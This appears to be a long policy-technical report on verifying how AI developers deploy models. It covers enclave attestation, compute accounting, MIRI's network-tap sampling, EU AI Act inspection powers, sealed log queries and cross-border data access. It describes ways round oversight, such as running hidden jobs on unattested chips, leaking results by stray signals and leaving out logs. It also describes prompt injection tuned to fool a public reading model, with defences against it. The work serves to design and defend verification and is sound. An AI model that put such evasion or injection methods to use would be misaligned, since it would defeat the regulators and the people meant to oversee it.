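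Other companies are taking an approach similar to Apple's. *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (Kerner, 2026) reports that the Canadian developer Cohere plans to publish all the serving software for its confidential service, so that independent auditors can confirm that it does not log or leak data. *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI announced on 25 November 2026 that it was testing Private Inference with a small group of business customers. The system processes prompts in confidential environments that customers can verify.

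Miller (2026), in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, explains that outsiders can check such a service by comparing its attestation report with the hashes of published code, much as the parties to the medical test check their enclave. Public logs keep old reports, so an auditor can later find out what ran on a given day.

Publishing this material does not guarantee that a provider is secure. Miller describes how the security researcher HD Moore put fake secrets into prompts and watched for anyone who tried to use them. Afterwards OpenRouter, a company that passes customers' prompts to many providers, disconnected three providers, apparently including Phala, which runs only enclave-based services. A prompt can leak before it reaches an enclave, so the disconnection alone does not show that anyone broke one. Miller calls the news troubling because enclave-based providers carry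 at most 0.5 percent of OpenRouter's traffic.

Providers of these services mainly promise privacy, and they can keep prompts private while switching models. For enforcement, the attestation report would need to include the hash of the weights, and the audit result would need to appear in the same public log. The regulator could then buy the service under another name and check that the hashes match. Hospitals could also set their software to reject any answer without a valid report, which would protect them even if the developer served other customers from unverified machines.

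### What an enclave cannot show

An attestation report describes one machine. A developer with 10,000 GPUs could run the audited model in enclaves on 100 of them and use the other 9,900 to serve an unaudited model abroad or train a successor. The reports from the 100 could all be correct, and the developer would not request reports for the rest.

Proving that no hidden job ran requires an account of all the computing that took place. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a proposal called FlexHEG, which would put a second processor next to each AI chip in a tamper-proof casing. This processor would record how much computing the chip did and for what. If the declared jobs used all the chip's capacity, none would be left for a hidden job. The design is at an early stage, and it could not account for computing on chips that lack the extra processor.

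How much this matters depends on the rule. A regulator that only has to make sure hospitals get the approved model can rely on the hospitals to check the attestation reports they receive. But no customer can do that checking when a rule covers what a company trains or which models it uses internally.

### Network taps and random challenges

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft by Cankaya from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes a system meant to cover everything that runs in a data centre. Cankaya designed the system for an agreement between rival states such as the United States and China. It does not rely on enclaves for this, because a state is unlikely to trust a commercial chip maker to resist pressure from its own government or foreign ones.

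The system records evidence first and examines a small part of it later:

1. Network taps copy all the traffic that enters or leaves a group of perhaps a few hundred AI chips. They hash the traffic and send the verifier only signed hashes, which commit the operator to the data without revealing them.
2. The operator keeps the original traffic, or the means to reproduce it, and lists which job each group of hashes belongs to.
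3. The verifier picks hashes at random. The operator has to put the matching data into a secure room inside its own data centre, with no outside network connection apart from controlled links.
4. At least three sets of computers in the room, trusted respectively by the operator, the verifier and a third party, check the data against the hashes and run the job again.
5. If they all agree, they release a minimal result, such as confirmation that the sampled jobs followed the rules.

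If the operator cannot produce matching data, it fails the check. A rerun that gives a different answer is harder to interpret, because the cause could be cheating or a technical fault. Small rounding differences can change a model's output, so the operator must also record the type of chip, the software versions, how it divided the model among chips and how many requests it processed together. Cankaya argues that with this information, exact reruns are possible.

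Random sampling keeps the work manageable. If a share q of the records breaks the rules and the verifier checks n of them, the probability of finding at least one violation is

P = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ,

provided that each check recognises a violation when it sees one. Suppose the developer answers one medical question in 1,000 with an unaudited model. With 300 checks, the verifier has a 26 percent chance of catching it:

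1 − 0.999³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.26.

If one record in a thousand breaks the rules, 3,000 random checks have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one violation, whether the service answers a million questions a day or a billion. If only one record in a million breaks them, the chance falls to 0.3 percent. Sampling is therefore likely to catch a routine practice but will probably miss a single small job.

Zero-knowledge proofs could eventually replace the secure room. Cankaya calculates that 100 GPUs in a fleet of 200,000 could produce about 11,000 proofs a day for a 13-billion-parameter model. If every proof passed, the verifier could be 95 percent confident that less than 0.028 percent of requests broke the rules.

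The formula covers only work that leaves a record. The sample misses jobs run on undeclared machines and jobs whose results leave the building by radio or through the power lines. Cankaya therefore requires guards, inspections and jamming of stray signals. As an optional check for spare capacity, the verifier could fill a machine's memory with random data and ask for pieces of it back at short notice. Much of this still needs engineering. Nobody has yet built the tap's filter against hidden signals in fixed hardware, as Cankaya wants, and Cankaya calls the draft's threat model under-developed.

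The design also conflicts with confidential services. If a hospital sends encrypted questions to an enclave, a tap outside the enclave records only ciphertext, and a developer that can't read the questions can't supply them for a rerun. The enclave could save the questions under a key that works only in the secure room, but they would then stay in the developer's data centre, possibly abroad, for as long as the verifier might ask for them. A regulator may have to choose between a complete record of what a company ran and a service that keeps no patient data.

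### How ready the methods are

Ansari's two papers each rate 20 methods of governing AI on a four-point scale, from "currently deployable" to "speculative". The April paper covers hardware, and the September paper covers models in use.

| Method | Paper | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Physical inspection of data centres | April | Currently deployable |
| Enclaves that attest work on AI chips, at the standard governance needs | April | Requires R&D |
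| Enclaves that attest a model's answers | September | Near-term |
| A hardware-backed certificate for each answer | September | Requires R&D |
| Zero-knowledge proofs of answers | September | Requires R&D |
| Reports of test results | September | Currently deployable, but unsigned |

Some of these ratings already look too cautious. The April paper names the lack of multi-GPU enclaves as the central limitation, but GLM-5.1 has since run in an enclave with eight GPUs. The September paper defines "requires R&D" as roughly five to ten years away, but Schnabl and colleagues had a prototype that issued a certificate for each answer in 2025, and FlashProve has since produced proofs for a very large model, though at a high cost. The ratings are also largely one person's judgment. A second rater scored seven of the September paper's methods and agreed on five.

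The April paper finds that the methods a treaty would need most, such as meters built into chips, are the least mature. Developing the meters could take 18 months to four years, and getting them into enough chips could take another four years. Ansari argues that the meters need not be tamper-proof, as long as tampering leaves evidence that inspectors can find.

The September paper's conclusions about attackers have held up better than its timetable. Fifteen of its 20 methods build on technology already in commercial use, but it rates none as adequate when a state operates the machines, and 17 as inadequate. The physical attacks described earlier support this assessment for enclaves. Physical inspection is the only verification method deployable today, according to the April paper, and Cankaya's system also depends on it.

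## Meeting a regulator's legal right to inspect

A developer can decline a voluntary test but cannot lawfully refuse an authority with a statutory power to inspect. In the European Union, the AI Act of 2024 gives such powers to national market surveillance authorities, which police products on sale, and to the European Commission, which acts through its AI Office. These powers are broad enough to cover most of the tests described so far, but it is less clear how an enclave fits them, because lawmakers wrote many of the provisions with documents, premises and copies in mind.

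### What European authorities may demand

| Provision | Applies to | What the authority can demand | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 74 | High-risk systems | Documentation, datasets and, as a last resort, source code | Developers' duties start in December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Article 75a | Systems that the AI Office supervises | Entry to premises, copies of records, explanations, retention of data | In force since summer 2026 |
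| Article 91 | General-purpose models | Documents and information | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
| Article 92 | General-purpose models | A technical evaluation of the model | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 |

For high-risk systems, which include AI for uses such as hiring and AI in many regulated products, the European Commission's *Article 74* (consolidated text, July 2026) gives authorities full access to the developer's documentation and to its training, validation and testing data, as far as their task requires. They get source code only if they need it to judge whether the system meets the requirements, and only after other tests have failed to settle this. They can also make some checks remotely, such as obtaining samples under a cover identity, which the EU's general law on product surveillance permits. This would allow the surprise tests suggested earlier.

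The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the duties that these powers enforce. The requirements for high-risk systems now start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. If the medical model counts as a medical device, the later date would normally apply. Until then, the regulator would have to rely on medical-device law or the developer's consent.

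The same regulation added Article 75a, which covers systems that a developer builds on its own general-purpose model, and AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. AI Office officials can enter a company's premises in the EU, copy its records, seal rooms and question staff. Where national law requires a court's permission, the judge can check whether the measures are arbitrary or excessive but can't review whether the inspection is necessary. The AI Office's role excludes regulated products, so a national authority would inspect the medical chatbot.

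Articles 91 and 92 cover the general-purpose models that such systems are built on. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter IX* lists Article 91 as a power to request documentation and information. The European Commission's *Article 92* lets the AI Office evaluate a model through an API, other technical means or source code if that information is not enough to judge compliance, or if the office is investigating a systemic risk. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gives 2 August 2026 as the start of enforcement. Developers of models released before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

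The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out what an Article 92 evaluation can involve. The Commission can ask for the weights, access to the hosting infrastructure, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while it runs. It can also ask for every level of access that the developer's employees have, which is close to what Apollo Research proposed for outside evaluators. The developer must not impose constraints that "materially impede" the evaluation, and the Commission can require the developer to switch off logging of what the evaluators do.

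Under Article 78 of the EU AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu), authorities may request only data that is strictly necessary, must secure it, and must delete it once they no longer need it. These duties already apply.

In the United States, the frontier AI bills of late 2026 are proposals, so no authority can yet rely on them for an inspection.

### Where the rules mention enclaves

Articles 74, 78 and 92 do not mention enclaves, and neither do the Commission's detailed rules on evaluations. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), a voluntary code for developers of the most capable models, calls for confidential computing "as appropriate", with attested trusted execution environments, to protect unreleased weights from theft while a model runs. It does not propose using enclaves for inspections.

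The Commission could still choose to use an enclave, since a decision requesting access has to specify the technical means and conditions. It would have good reason to do so, because an authority that never holds the weights cannot leak them and has no copy to delete. A developer would have a weaker basis for insisting on an enclave. If it offered one that released only ten scores when the evaluators needed to examine activations, the Commission could treat the limit as a constraint that materially impedes the evaluation.

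The Commission may order the developer to switch off any log of the evaluators' commands that the developer can read, which is another reason to encrypt the log under the inspector's key. Documents sent to the Commission digitally need a qualified electronic signature, which EU law ties to an identified person. A chip's signature on an attestation report does not meet this requirement, so a person would also have to sign the enclave's result.

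The code is also the main text on how much access outside evaluators should get when no authority has ordered an evaluation. Developers that sign it promise to give evaluators adequate access, including, where appropriate, to activations, gradients and the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. The code defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for the purpose, whether the developer follows best practice, the state of the art or a more innovative approach. It gives 20 business days as a suitable minimum for most evaluations.

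Charnock and colleagues object that the definition does not tell a developer what to provide. They match its three standards to black-box, grey-box and white-box access, and suggest that white-box access might be suitable where privacy-preserving tools can support it. On that reading, a working enclave strengthens the case for deeper access because it makes the risk of theft a weaker reason to refuse. As a practical drawback of enclaves, they note that all the parties in the 2024 trial still had to be online at the same time.

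Developers that sign the code also promise not to store or analyse an outside evaluator's inputs and outputs without permission. If the evaluation ran in an enclave, the evaluator could check that they keep this promise.

### Precedents for inspecting data in place

Article 74 gives the regulator access to the developer's data. The hospital's patient records are not part of that data unless the developer used them, so the regulator needs a separate legal basis for the medical test.

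The European Health Data Space, an EU regulation from 2025, should eventually provide one. Most of its rules on reusing health data apply from March 2029. A public body or researcher will apply to a national health data access body for a permit. Permitted purposes include regulatory work and testing algorithms, including AI systems. The permit holder will then work in a secure processing environment, a computer system that admits only named people, logs what they do and lets them take out only non-personal results.

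This is close to what the medical test needs, and it includes a public institution to approve requests. However, a secure processing environment does not have to be an enclave. The rules protect patients from the data user, but the organisation that runs the environment may be able to read everything in it. A developer that sent its weights there would have to trust that organisation. Running the environment inside an enclave would reduce the need for that trust, and the health data access body could still decide who gets a permit and which results may leave.

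The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, is a useful precedent for handling a company's objections. Under Article 40, very large platforms must give approved researchers data for studying systemic risks. A national coordinator sends the platform a reasoned request, and the platform has 15 days to ask for changes. It can argue that it does not have the data, or that access would seriously weaken security or expose trade secrets, but it must propose another way to provide what the researchers need. The coordinator then decides. More detailed rules, in effect since October 2025, allow access through secure processing environments.

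A similar procedure would suit enclave inspections. In the voluntary tests described earlier, every party had to approve the code, so any of them could stop the test. A developer under investigation should not have that veto. It could object to a query, for example because the results would reveal its model's architecture, but it would have to suggest another way to answer the question. The regulator or a court could approve the query without the developer's agreement.

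The AI Act provides for on-site inspection in one narrow case. When a police force or immigration authority develops certain high-risk systems, Article 78 requires the technical documentation to stay on that authority's premises, and only inspectors with the right security clearance can see it. They can still obtain a copy on request.

### A question about user logs

Suppose the medical model has been on sale for a year. Patients have complained to the regulator that it recommends dangerous doses, but the developer has reported no serious incidents. The regulator wants to know how often, between September and November, the model recommended more than the official maximum dose to a user who later wrote that they had fallen ill. The answer is in the developer's logs, which hold a million conversations about people's health. If the regulator copied the logs, it would expose all those conversations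 to find a few incidents.

An enclave could answer the question without giving the regulator the conversations. The logs would ideally be sealed from the start:

1. The enclave creates a key pair and publishes the public key with its attestation report. The hardware ties the private key to the measured program, so no other program can use it.
2. The service encrypts each conversation with the public key, and the developer stores only ciphertext.
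3. When the regulator has a question, the enclave loads the encrypted logs and the approved query, and decrypts the conversations in its own memory.
4. A language model with public weights reads the conversations, and the enclave releases only the agreed form of answer.

This works best if the service runs in an enclave. Otherwise the developer's ordinary servers handle each conversation before encrypting it, and the developer could keep a readable copy. Sealed logs would also ease the conflict described in the previous section between keeping a record and running a confidential service. But they still contain patient data, so the developer could no longer tell its customers that it keeps none.

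The approved query for the medical model might look like this.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Question | In how many conversations did the model recommend more than the official maximum dose, and the user later report illness? |
| Scope rule | Conversations from 1 September to 30 November, this question only, no names or quotations |
| Reading | The model reads each conversation separately and answers yes or no |
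| Answer | None, 1 to 9, 10 to 99, or 100 or more |
| Access record | Time, signatures, the range released, and hashes of the query, the reading model and the log files |

Before the model reads anything, the enclave compares the regulator's request with the scope rule. If an official replaced the question about doses with one about abortion, the enclave would reject the request and record the attempt. If a second language model made this comparison, officials could reword their questions within an agreed subject, but a cleverly worded request might get past the model. A legal inspection should therefore require an exact match with the signed text.

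A short conventional program counts the yes answers and picks the range. With four possible ranges, the result carries at most two bits of information, so it could not contain a patient's name even if the reading model malfunctioned badly.

Sealed logs also have to remain usable for years, because developers that sign the code promise to keep incident documentation for at least five. If the private key works on only one chip, a hardware failure could make the logs unreadable. Any update to the program also changes its measurement, which locks it out of the logs. The parties therefore need a way to move the key to a new enclave, and whoever can approve that move can also choose which program reads the logs.

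### When the reading model makes mistakes

Incidents are rare, so even a small rate of false alarms can swamp them. Suppose the million conversations contain 50 real incidents, and the reading model recognises 90 percent of these but wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the other conversations. It would flag

0.9 × 50 + 0.001 × 999,950 ≈ 1,045

conversations, of which only 45, or about 4 percent, are real incidents. The regulator would receive the answer "100 or more" when the true number was 50.

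A second model could reread the flagged conversations. If it kept 90 percent of the real incidents and 1 percent of the false alarms, about 51 conversations would remain, roughly 40 of them real incidents, and the answer would correctly be "10 to 99". This optimistically assumes that the two models make unrelated errors. Both might misread the same medical abbreviation or mistake a nurse's exam question for a real case.

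The regulator can measure what share of incidents the model misses. It could invent 200 conversations that contain incidents and send them encrypted to the enclave, which would mix them with the real ones and leave them out of the final count. If the model finds 180, its true detection rate is probably between about 85 and 94 percent. The invented conversations have to resemble real ones closely, or the result will be a poor guide to how well the model detects incidents in real conversations.

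False alarms are harder to measure without exposing someone's data, because a person has to read real conversations. Medically trained reviewers bound by confidentiality could read a random 100 of the 1,045 flagged conversations in a supervised room. They would find about four real incidents, which would show that most of the flags were wrong. Exposing 100 conversations instead of a million seems justified to avoid a false accusation.

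Some errors come from missing information. A user who reports feeling ill after taking a high dose may have caught the flu, and neither a better model nor a human reviewer could identify the cause from the conversation alone.

### Text that misleads the reading model

A conversation can also contain text written to mislead the reading model, an attack called prompt injection. For example, the developer could make its service add a line to risky answers saying that the conversation is a fictional exercise. Because the reading model's weights are public, the developer could test different wordings on its own copy until one worked reliably.

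Fooling the reading model is harder if the enclave chooses the model at random after the logs are sealed. Suppose the parties approve five models, and a text fools two of them. For each conversation, the enclave picks two of the five at random and counts an incident if either reports one. The text works only if the enclave picks the two models it fools, a one in ten chance, since there are ten possible pairs. Using two models also raises the number of false alarms, because either can cause one.

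Each party could also add its own detector for misleading text and keep it secret, so that the other party could not practise against it. A secret detector is hidden code with access to patients' conversations, much like the redacted inference code in the Gemini pilots. The enclave should therefore give it no network access and accept only a yes or no from it for each conversation. Reading the conversations separately also limits the damage from a misleading text, which can then change only the verdict on its own conversation.

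A developer that controls the logs has an easier way to hide an incident, however. It can leave the conversation out.

### Who chooses the inputs

An attestation report can show that the approved program read a certain set of files, but not that the developer supplied all its logs. To make later deletions detectable, the service can link each record to the one before it:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ cᵢ),

where H is a hash function, cᵢ is the encrypted conversation number i and ‖ again means joining end to end. If the service publishes the latest value every day, the developer can't remove or alter an old conversation without changing every value after it.

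A conversation that was never added to the chain leaves no gap in it. To detect such omissions, the regulator could use the service under a cover identity, hold conversations that resemble incidents, and later check through the enclave whether they are in the log. By the sampling formula in the previous section, 300 test conversations have a 95 percent chance of exposing a developer that randomly leaves out one in a hundred such conversations. This would not work if the developer recognised the test accounts and logged their conversations faithfully. The previous section also discusses the wider problem of proving that no unrecorded service ran on other machines.

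The regulator should also secure the records before it reveals its question, because a developer that learns the question while it can still edit the logs knows which conversations to remove. Article 75a lets the AI Office order a company to retain data. A hash of the log files, taken on the day of the order, would show whether the company had complied.

Honest developers also lose evidence. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Safety & Security Chapter* warns in a recital that information about a serious incident is often scattered, and may be lost or overwritten by the time a developer learns of the incident. This is a reason to record evidence routinely, before anyone has a specific question.

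### Where a fixed question falls short

A fixed query works well when the regulator knows what it is looking for and a count would answer its question. For example, the regulator could check whether dangerous doses became more common after an update in March, or whether a promised fix worked. The developer and its users give up little privacy, and the regulator can repeat the same query every month.

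Investigators rarely stop at their first question. If the answer is "10 to 99", the regulator will want to know whether the cases involve one drug, what caused them and whether anyone at the company knew. A second query could show whether one drug is involved. The cause might be clear only to someone who reads the conversations and notices that the dangerous answers all follow the same outdated guideline, which nobody had thought to ask about. Investigators would have to search emails and other records and interview people to find out what the staff knew.

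In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that auditors should be free to adjust the scope of an audit as issues emerge, and should examine a company's practices as a whole as well as its models. They define four levels of assurance and consider the top two not yet feasible. An auditor can rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest level. An enclave doesn't provide that assurance by itself, because a company can deceive the auditor by supplying false inputs to a program that runs exactly as agreed.

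Under the AI Act, authorities have to try less intrusive methods before they ask for source code, and they could sensibly treat user logs the same way. The regulator would start with a sealed query, then read a sample of the flagged conversations, and copy records or search premises if the answers justified it. A worrying answer would help the regulator show that the next step is necessary. If the developer supplied the inputs, the regulator should give less weight to a reassuring answer.

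Sealed queries should add to an authority's powers, not replace them. If the law allowed only approved questions, a developer could defeat an inspection by making sure no approved question covered the problem.

### Evidence and appeals

A court will ask about the chain of custody, meaning where a piece of evidence came from and who has handled it since. The enclave's access record covers part of this well, because it links the answer to a particular query, reading model and set of log files, and anyone with those files can check the hashes. The record does not cover what happened before the service sealed the conversation.

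A developer's lawyers could also challenge the signature on the record by arguing that somebody forged the report, since researchers have extracted attestation keys with cheap equipment. The regulator would then need evidence about the machine, such as its place on the approved-chip list and a record of who guarded it. An attestation report from a server in the developer's own building would be weak evidence in the developer's favour, for the reasons given earlier.

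The count is also poor proof that anyone was harmed. In a serious-incident report under the code, the developer has to describe the harm, the victim or affected group, the chain of events and, in its analysis of the cause, the model's outputs and the inputs that led to them. A count of "10 to 99" includes none of these details. As suggested earlier for disputed scores, the enclave should keep the flagged conversations sealed, so that a court or another agreed authority could order them opened. In the example with two reading models, this would mean opening about 51 conversations and leaving the other 999,949 closed. Those 51 originals, with their places in the hash chain, would be far better evidence than the count.

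The developer must also be able to contest the finding. Before the European Commission fines the developer of a general-purpose model, the developer has at least 21 days to respond in writing to the preliminary findings and can ask for access to the file. The Commission normally shows unredacted documents only to named outside lawyers and experts, who may not pass them on to the developer. The Commission could let these experts rerun the query in the enclave, test the reading model on their own examples and read the flagged conversations. Without such access, the developer would have to respond to a number it could not examine.

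The enclave could settle simpler disputes before they reach that stage. Suppose the developer says that 30 of the flagged conversations came from its own safety testers. Both sides could approve a second query that checks whether the accounts behind those conversations belonged to the test team. The enclave would record every appeal, including rejected ones, so the record would show if a developer kept rewording its query until a flag disappeared. Brundage and colleagues likewise recommend giving companies structured opportunities to correct factual errors without undue influence over the conclusions.

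This procedure assumes that a wrongly accused developer can find evidence to clear itself. It often can, but not when the missing fact is about a stranger, such as whether an anonymous user was really ill. A person should decide those cases after reading the original conversation.

### The dispute over built-in government access

Sealed logs that a regulator can query resemble exceptional access, the usual name for designing encrypted products so that the authorities can read the contents with a warrant. Police and intelligence agencies have repeatedly asked companies to build products this way, and security researchers have opposed it for decades.

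*Keys Under Doormats* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2015) sets out the main technical objections to exceptional access. Modern systems often discard encryption keys after use, so that someone who steals a key later cannot read old messages, and exceptional access would end this protection. It would also make systems more complex, which creates flaws. Finally, whoever held the access keys would become a target for criminals and foreign states. Access built for the authorities had already been misused in Greece, where intruders used the lawful wiretapping functions in Vodafone's network in 2004 and 2005 to listen to about 100 people, including the prime minister.

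Later replies tried to narrow the access. Levy and Robinson (2018), two British security officials, argued in *Principles for a More Informed Exceptional Access Debate* that access should be targeted and transparent, and never give governments unfettered access to user data. They suggested that a messaging company could silently add an investigator to a suspect's encrypted chat. Critics answered that users could no longer trust the company to tell them who was in a conversation. Savage (2018), in *Lawful Device Access without Mass Surveillance Risk*, proposed requiring police to have physical possession of a locked phone and to wait, for example, 72 hours before it opened. This would make secret or bulk searches impractical.

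An enclave query has some of the same limits. The regulator never holds a key, the scope is fixed in advance, each use leaves a record, and the answer may be only two bits long. A messaging company with end-to-end encryption cannot read its users' messages, so exceptional access would create a way to read them that does not exist now. Many AI developers can already read and store their users' conversations, so sealing those logs would reduce the number of people with access. To allow such queries, a confidential service that keeps no logs would have to start storing private data, and the 2015 objections to exceptional access would apply with much more force.

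The objection about discarded keys applies to the design above. If one key pair protects five years of conversations, anyone who extracts the private key can read all of them. The enclave could use a new key pair every week and delete each one when the period for keeping that week's logs ends. A thief who obtained one key would then get a week of conversations, but one who broke into the enclave might get every key not yet deleted. A store with millions of medical conversations would be valuable enough to justify the physical attacks described earlier.

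The limits on scope depend on people as much as on hardware. The same reading model can look for dangerous doses or for political opinions if someone changes the text of the query. *Bugs in Our Pockets* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) makes a similar argument about software that scans users' phones for illegal images, since a government could have other material added to the list. Signatures from the regulator and the developer protect users only if at least one of them can refuse, because a government that could order both to sign would not need to break the enclave.

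A third signature, from a court or a data protection authority, would make this harder, particularly if the enclave published the subject of every query after a fixed delay. The rule requiring three signatures should be part of the measured program, so that an outside group monitoring the service would notice a change even if a secrecy order stopped the developer from explaining it.

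## Keeping data out of another state's reach

The parties to the medical test may be under the jurisdiction of four governments, so the hospital needs to know who could be ordered to hand over the patient records and what they would be able to hand over.

### Orders follow the company

*Compelled Access Does Not Care Where Your Data Lives* (Bradshaw, 2026) explains that an order binds a company wherever it stores the data. US law was less clear on this in 2016, when an appeals court ruled that a US warrant did not reach emails Microsoft stored in Ireland. Congress responded in March 2018 with the CLOUD Act. Its main provision, in the U.S. Code's *Required preservation and disclosure of communications and records* (2021), requires providers of electronic communication and remote computing services to disclose data in their "possession, custody, or control", whether the data is inside or outside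 the United States. Investigators still need a warrant or other legal process. The US Justice Department maintains that the provision restored earlier law and gave investigators no new authority to acquire data.

Choosing a European cloud company does not always avoid the US CLOUD Act. According to the software industry group BSA, the Act applies to any provider subject to US jurisdiction, wherever it is based, so a French company with enough business in America could be covered too. *Scientific simulation meets AI sovereignty and the CLOUD Act* (Anthony, 2026) reports on a guide that graded seven of the largest cloud companies on control and found that none had a solution to the CLOUD Act.

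Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) lets US intelligence agencies target foreigners outside the United States. A special court approves the agencies' procedures for up to a year, and the agencies can then direct companies to help without returning to the court for each target. In 2024, Congress expanded the range of companies they can direct to include service providers with access to equipment that carries or stores communications, with exceptions for places such as homes and restaurants, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025). That wording could cover a data-centre operator that holds no encryption keys.

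Section 702 expired on 12 June 2026, but collection continues. Directives issued before that date stay in force until they expire, and the court can hold a company in contempt for disobeying an order to comply, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026). The Brennan Center for Justice, an advocacy group, says the latest approval came on 17 March 2026 and allows collection until March 2027. After that, the agencies would generally need a separate court order for each target, with probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent.

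Congress may revive the programme first. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) reports a push to do so through the annual defence bill, although the incoming Democratic majority would probably reform it. Some groups want agencies to get a warrant before they search the collected data for Americans' communications. A warrant requirement would not help people outside the United States (*The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute*, 2026).

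The agencies had an estimated 349,823 targets in 2025. They select targets by details such as phone numbers and email addresses, so a foreign minister's stored conversations with a medical chatbot would fit the programme much better than a hospital's database.

### What European law allows a company to hand over

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects personal data, including the patient records. Under Article 48, an order from a foreign court or authority to disclose personal data is enforceable in the EU only if it rests on an international agreement, such as a treaty on legal assistance. The GDPR's other grounds for sending data abroad still apply, but a company that complies without any such ground risks a fine of up to €20 million or 4 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. If it refuses, it may be in contempt of an American court.

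The Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, covers non-personal data that cloud providers hold in the EU. Model weights will often fall into this category. Article 32 requires providers to take adequate technical, legal and organisational measures against foreign government access that would conflict with European law. Without an international agreement, a provider may comply with a foreign order only under these conditions:

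- The foreign legal system requires orders to be specific and proportionate and to give reasons.
- A court there can review the provider's objection.
- That court can take account of interests that EU law protects.

Even then, the provider may hand over only the minimum, and it must normally tell the customer first.

Article 28 requires each provider to publish which jurisdiction governs the infrastructure behind each service and to describe in general terms its safeguards against access by foreign governments. Bradshaw says this only partly answers the question of who can be compelled. A customer who reads "France" in such a notice should still check who owns the provider.

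These rules make it legally risky for a host to obey a foreign order, but the host is still able to do so. On 3 June 2026 the European Commission proposed the Cloud and AI Development Act, which would go further. Großwald's *European Commission Tables Cloud and AI Development Act, Ring-Fencing Defence Procurement* lists four levels of assurance for cloud services that public bodies buy.

| Level | Main condition | What an enclave could contribute |
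|---|---|---|
| 1 | Infrastructure in the EU | Little, since ordinary attestation does not show location |
| 2 | Demonstrated independence from third countries | Evidence that the host cannot easily read the data |
| 3 | EU ownership, control and personnel criteria | Nothing on ownership |
| 4 | Full supply-chain transparency and control, with no third-country interference | Little, since the enclave itself relies on foreign chips with closed firmware |

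Member states would decide which level each part of the public sector needs. According to Agence Europe's *European Commission proposes sovereignty risk assessments for public cloud services*, the Commission could also recognise providers from some third countries at level 3, under strict conditions. Jones Day's *European Commission’s Proposed Cloud Sovereignty Framework Creates New Compliance Tiers* (2026) adds that the Commission could later extend the duty to assess these risks without a new law.

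The Commission is concerned about dependence on a few foreign companies. Inside Global Tech's *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act in Depth* (2026) reports Commission figures showing that European providers had about 29 percent of the European cloud market in 2017 and that their share has fallen since. The act is still a proposal, so a hospital can't yet demand a level 3 certificate under it.

### Four countries and three ways to hold the keys

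Suppose the hospital is in France, the developer in Canada and the regulator in Britain. The host is the French subsidiary of an American cloud company, and its data centre is near Paris. The parties can arrange the keys and the machine in three ways.

| Who receives an order | Host holds everyone's keys | Data holders' own services release keys after attestation | The machine also stands in the hospital |
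|---|---|---|---|
| Host's parent, from the United States | Readable records, weights and prompts | Encrypted files, message sizes and times, account details | Account details, and anything it can reach by remote management |
| Hospital, from France | Readable records | Readable records | Readable records, and a machine with the weights in protected memory |
| Developer, from Canada | Weights | Weights | Weights |
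| Regulator, from Britain | Prompts and results | Prompts and results | Prompts and results |

If the host holds the keys, the United States can order it to hand over everything in the test. France can also give orders to the subsidiary, and would get the Canadian weights that way. Britain could also send orders to the host in some serious criminal cases, because its CLOUD Act agreement with the United States lets its authorities send certain orders directly to American providers.

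Many cloud companies let customers supply their own keys. This doesn't help much if the company's key service uses those keys to decrypt the data, because the company can still decrypt it without the customer. The hospital therefore needs its own key service.

With that service, the host stores and relays ciphertext. The hospital releases its key only to an enclave that passes the checks described earlier, and the developer and regulator do the same with theirs. A host that receives an American order then hands over encrypted files and the sizes and times of messages.

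Moving the server into the hospital also removes the American company's physical access to it. The company should then have no remote-management account on the server, because US authorities could still order the company to use that account.

The hospital can always read its own records, and the developer can always read its own weights, so their governments could already demand these before anyone rented an enclave. But the regulator's results did not exist before the test, and they contain information from France. If they include full answers about patients, a British order could force the regulator to hand over part of the French records in all three arrangements.

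### What a host cannot read, it cannot hand over

Encryption protects data even when the host loses in court and wants to comply, whereas contracts and court challenges work only if the host keeps its promises or wins. When the messaging company Signal received an American grand jury subpoena in October 2026, it could provide only the dates an account was created and last connected, because it holds nothing else that would answer such a demand.

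An enclave extends some of this protection to data in use. The French subsidiary can truthfully tell an American court that it has no key, and its staff can't copy the key. Any later request for the key has to go to the hospital's own service, so the hospital learns about it. An investigator who wants the records would then have to approach France through a legal assistance treaty, as European law intends.

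The CLOUD Act itself does not force a provider to break its own encryption, though other laws might. Agreements under the act must be "encryption neutral", according to Morrison Foerster's *The CLOUD Act One Year Later*, so they neither require decryption nor stop a government from ordering it under its own law.

Signal's position is stronger than the host's, however, because Signal's servers never hold readable messages. The host owns a machine with readable records inside it, so a court would have to decide whether the host has "control" of them. The host could argue that the chip prevents it from reading the records. Investigators could reply that the physical attacks of 2025 were cheap, so the host could get the data if it tried. The outcome is uncertain, so the hospital should not rely on the host's argument to protect its data.

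### Ways round the enclave

A state that gets only ciphertext from the host might try other ways to read the data. Researchers have demonstrated some of these methods, and others depend on powers a government might claim.

| Method | How real it is |
|---|---|
| Demand readable data or keys from the host | An ordinary use of existing law |
| Attach hardware to the server and extract secrets | Researchers have demonstrated it; no public case of a court ordering it |
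| Order a change to the software | Governments have tried it with phones and cloud storage |
| Order a chip maker to certify a fake machine | Technically possible; no public case |
| Cut off the service, the chips or the updates | Within the power of companies and their governments |

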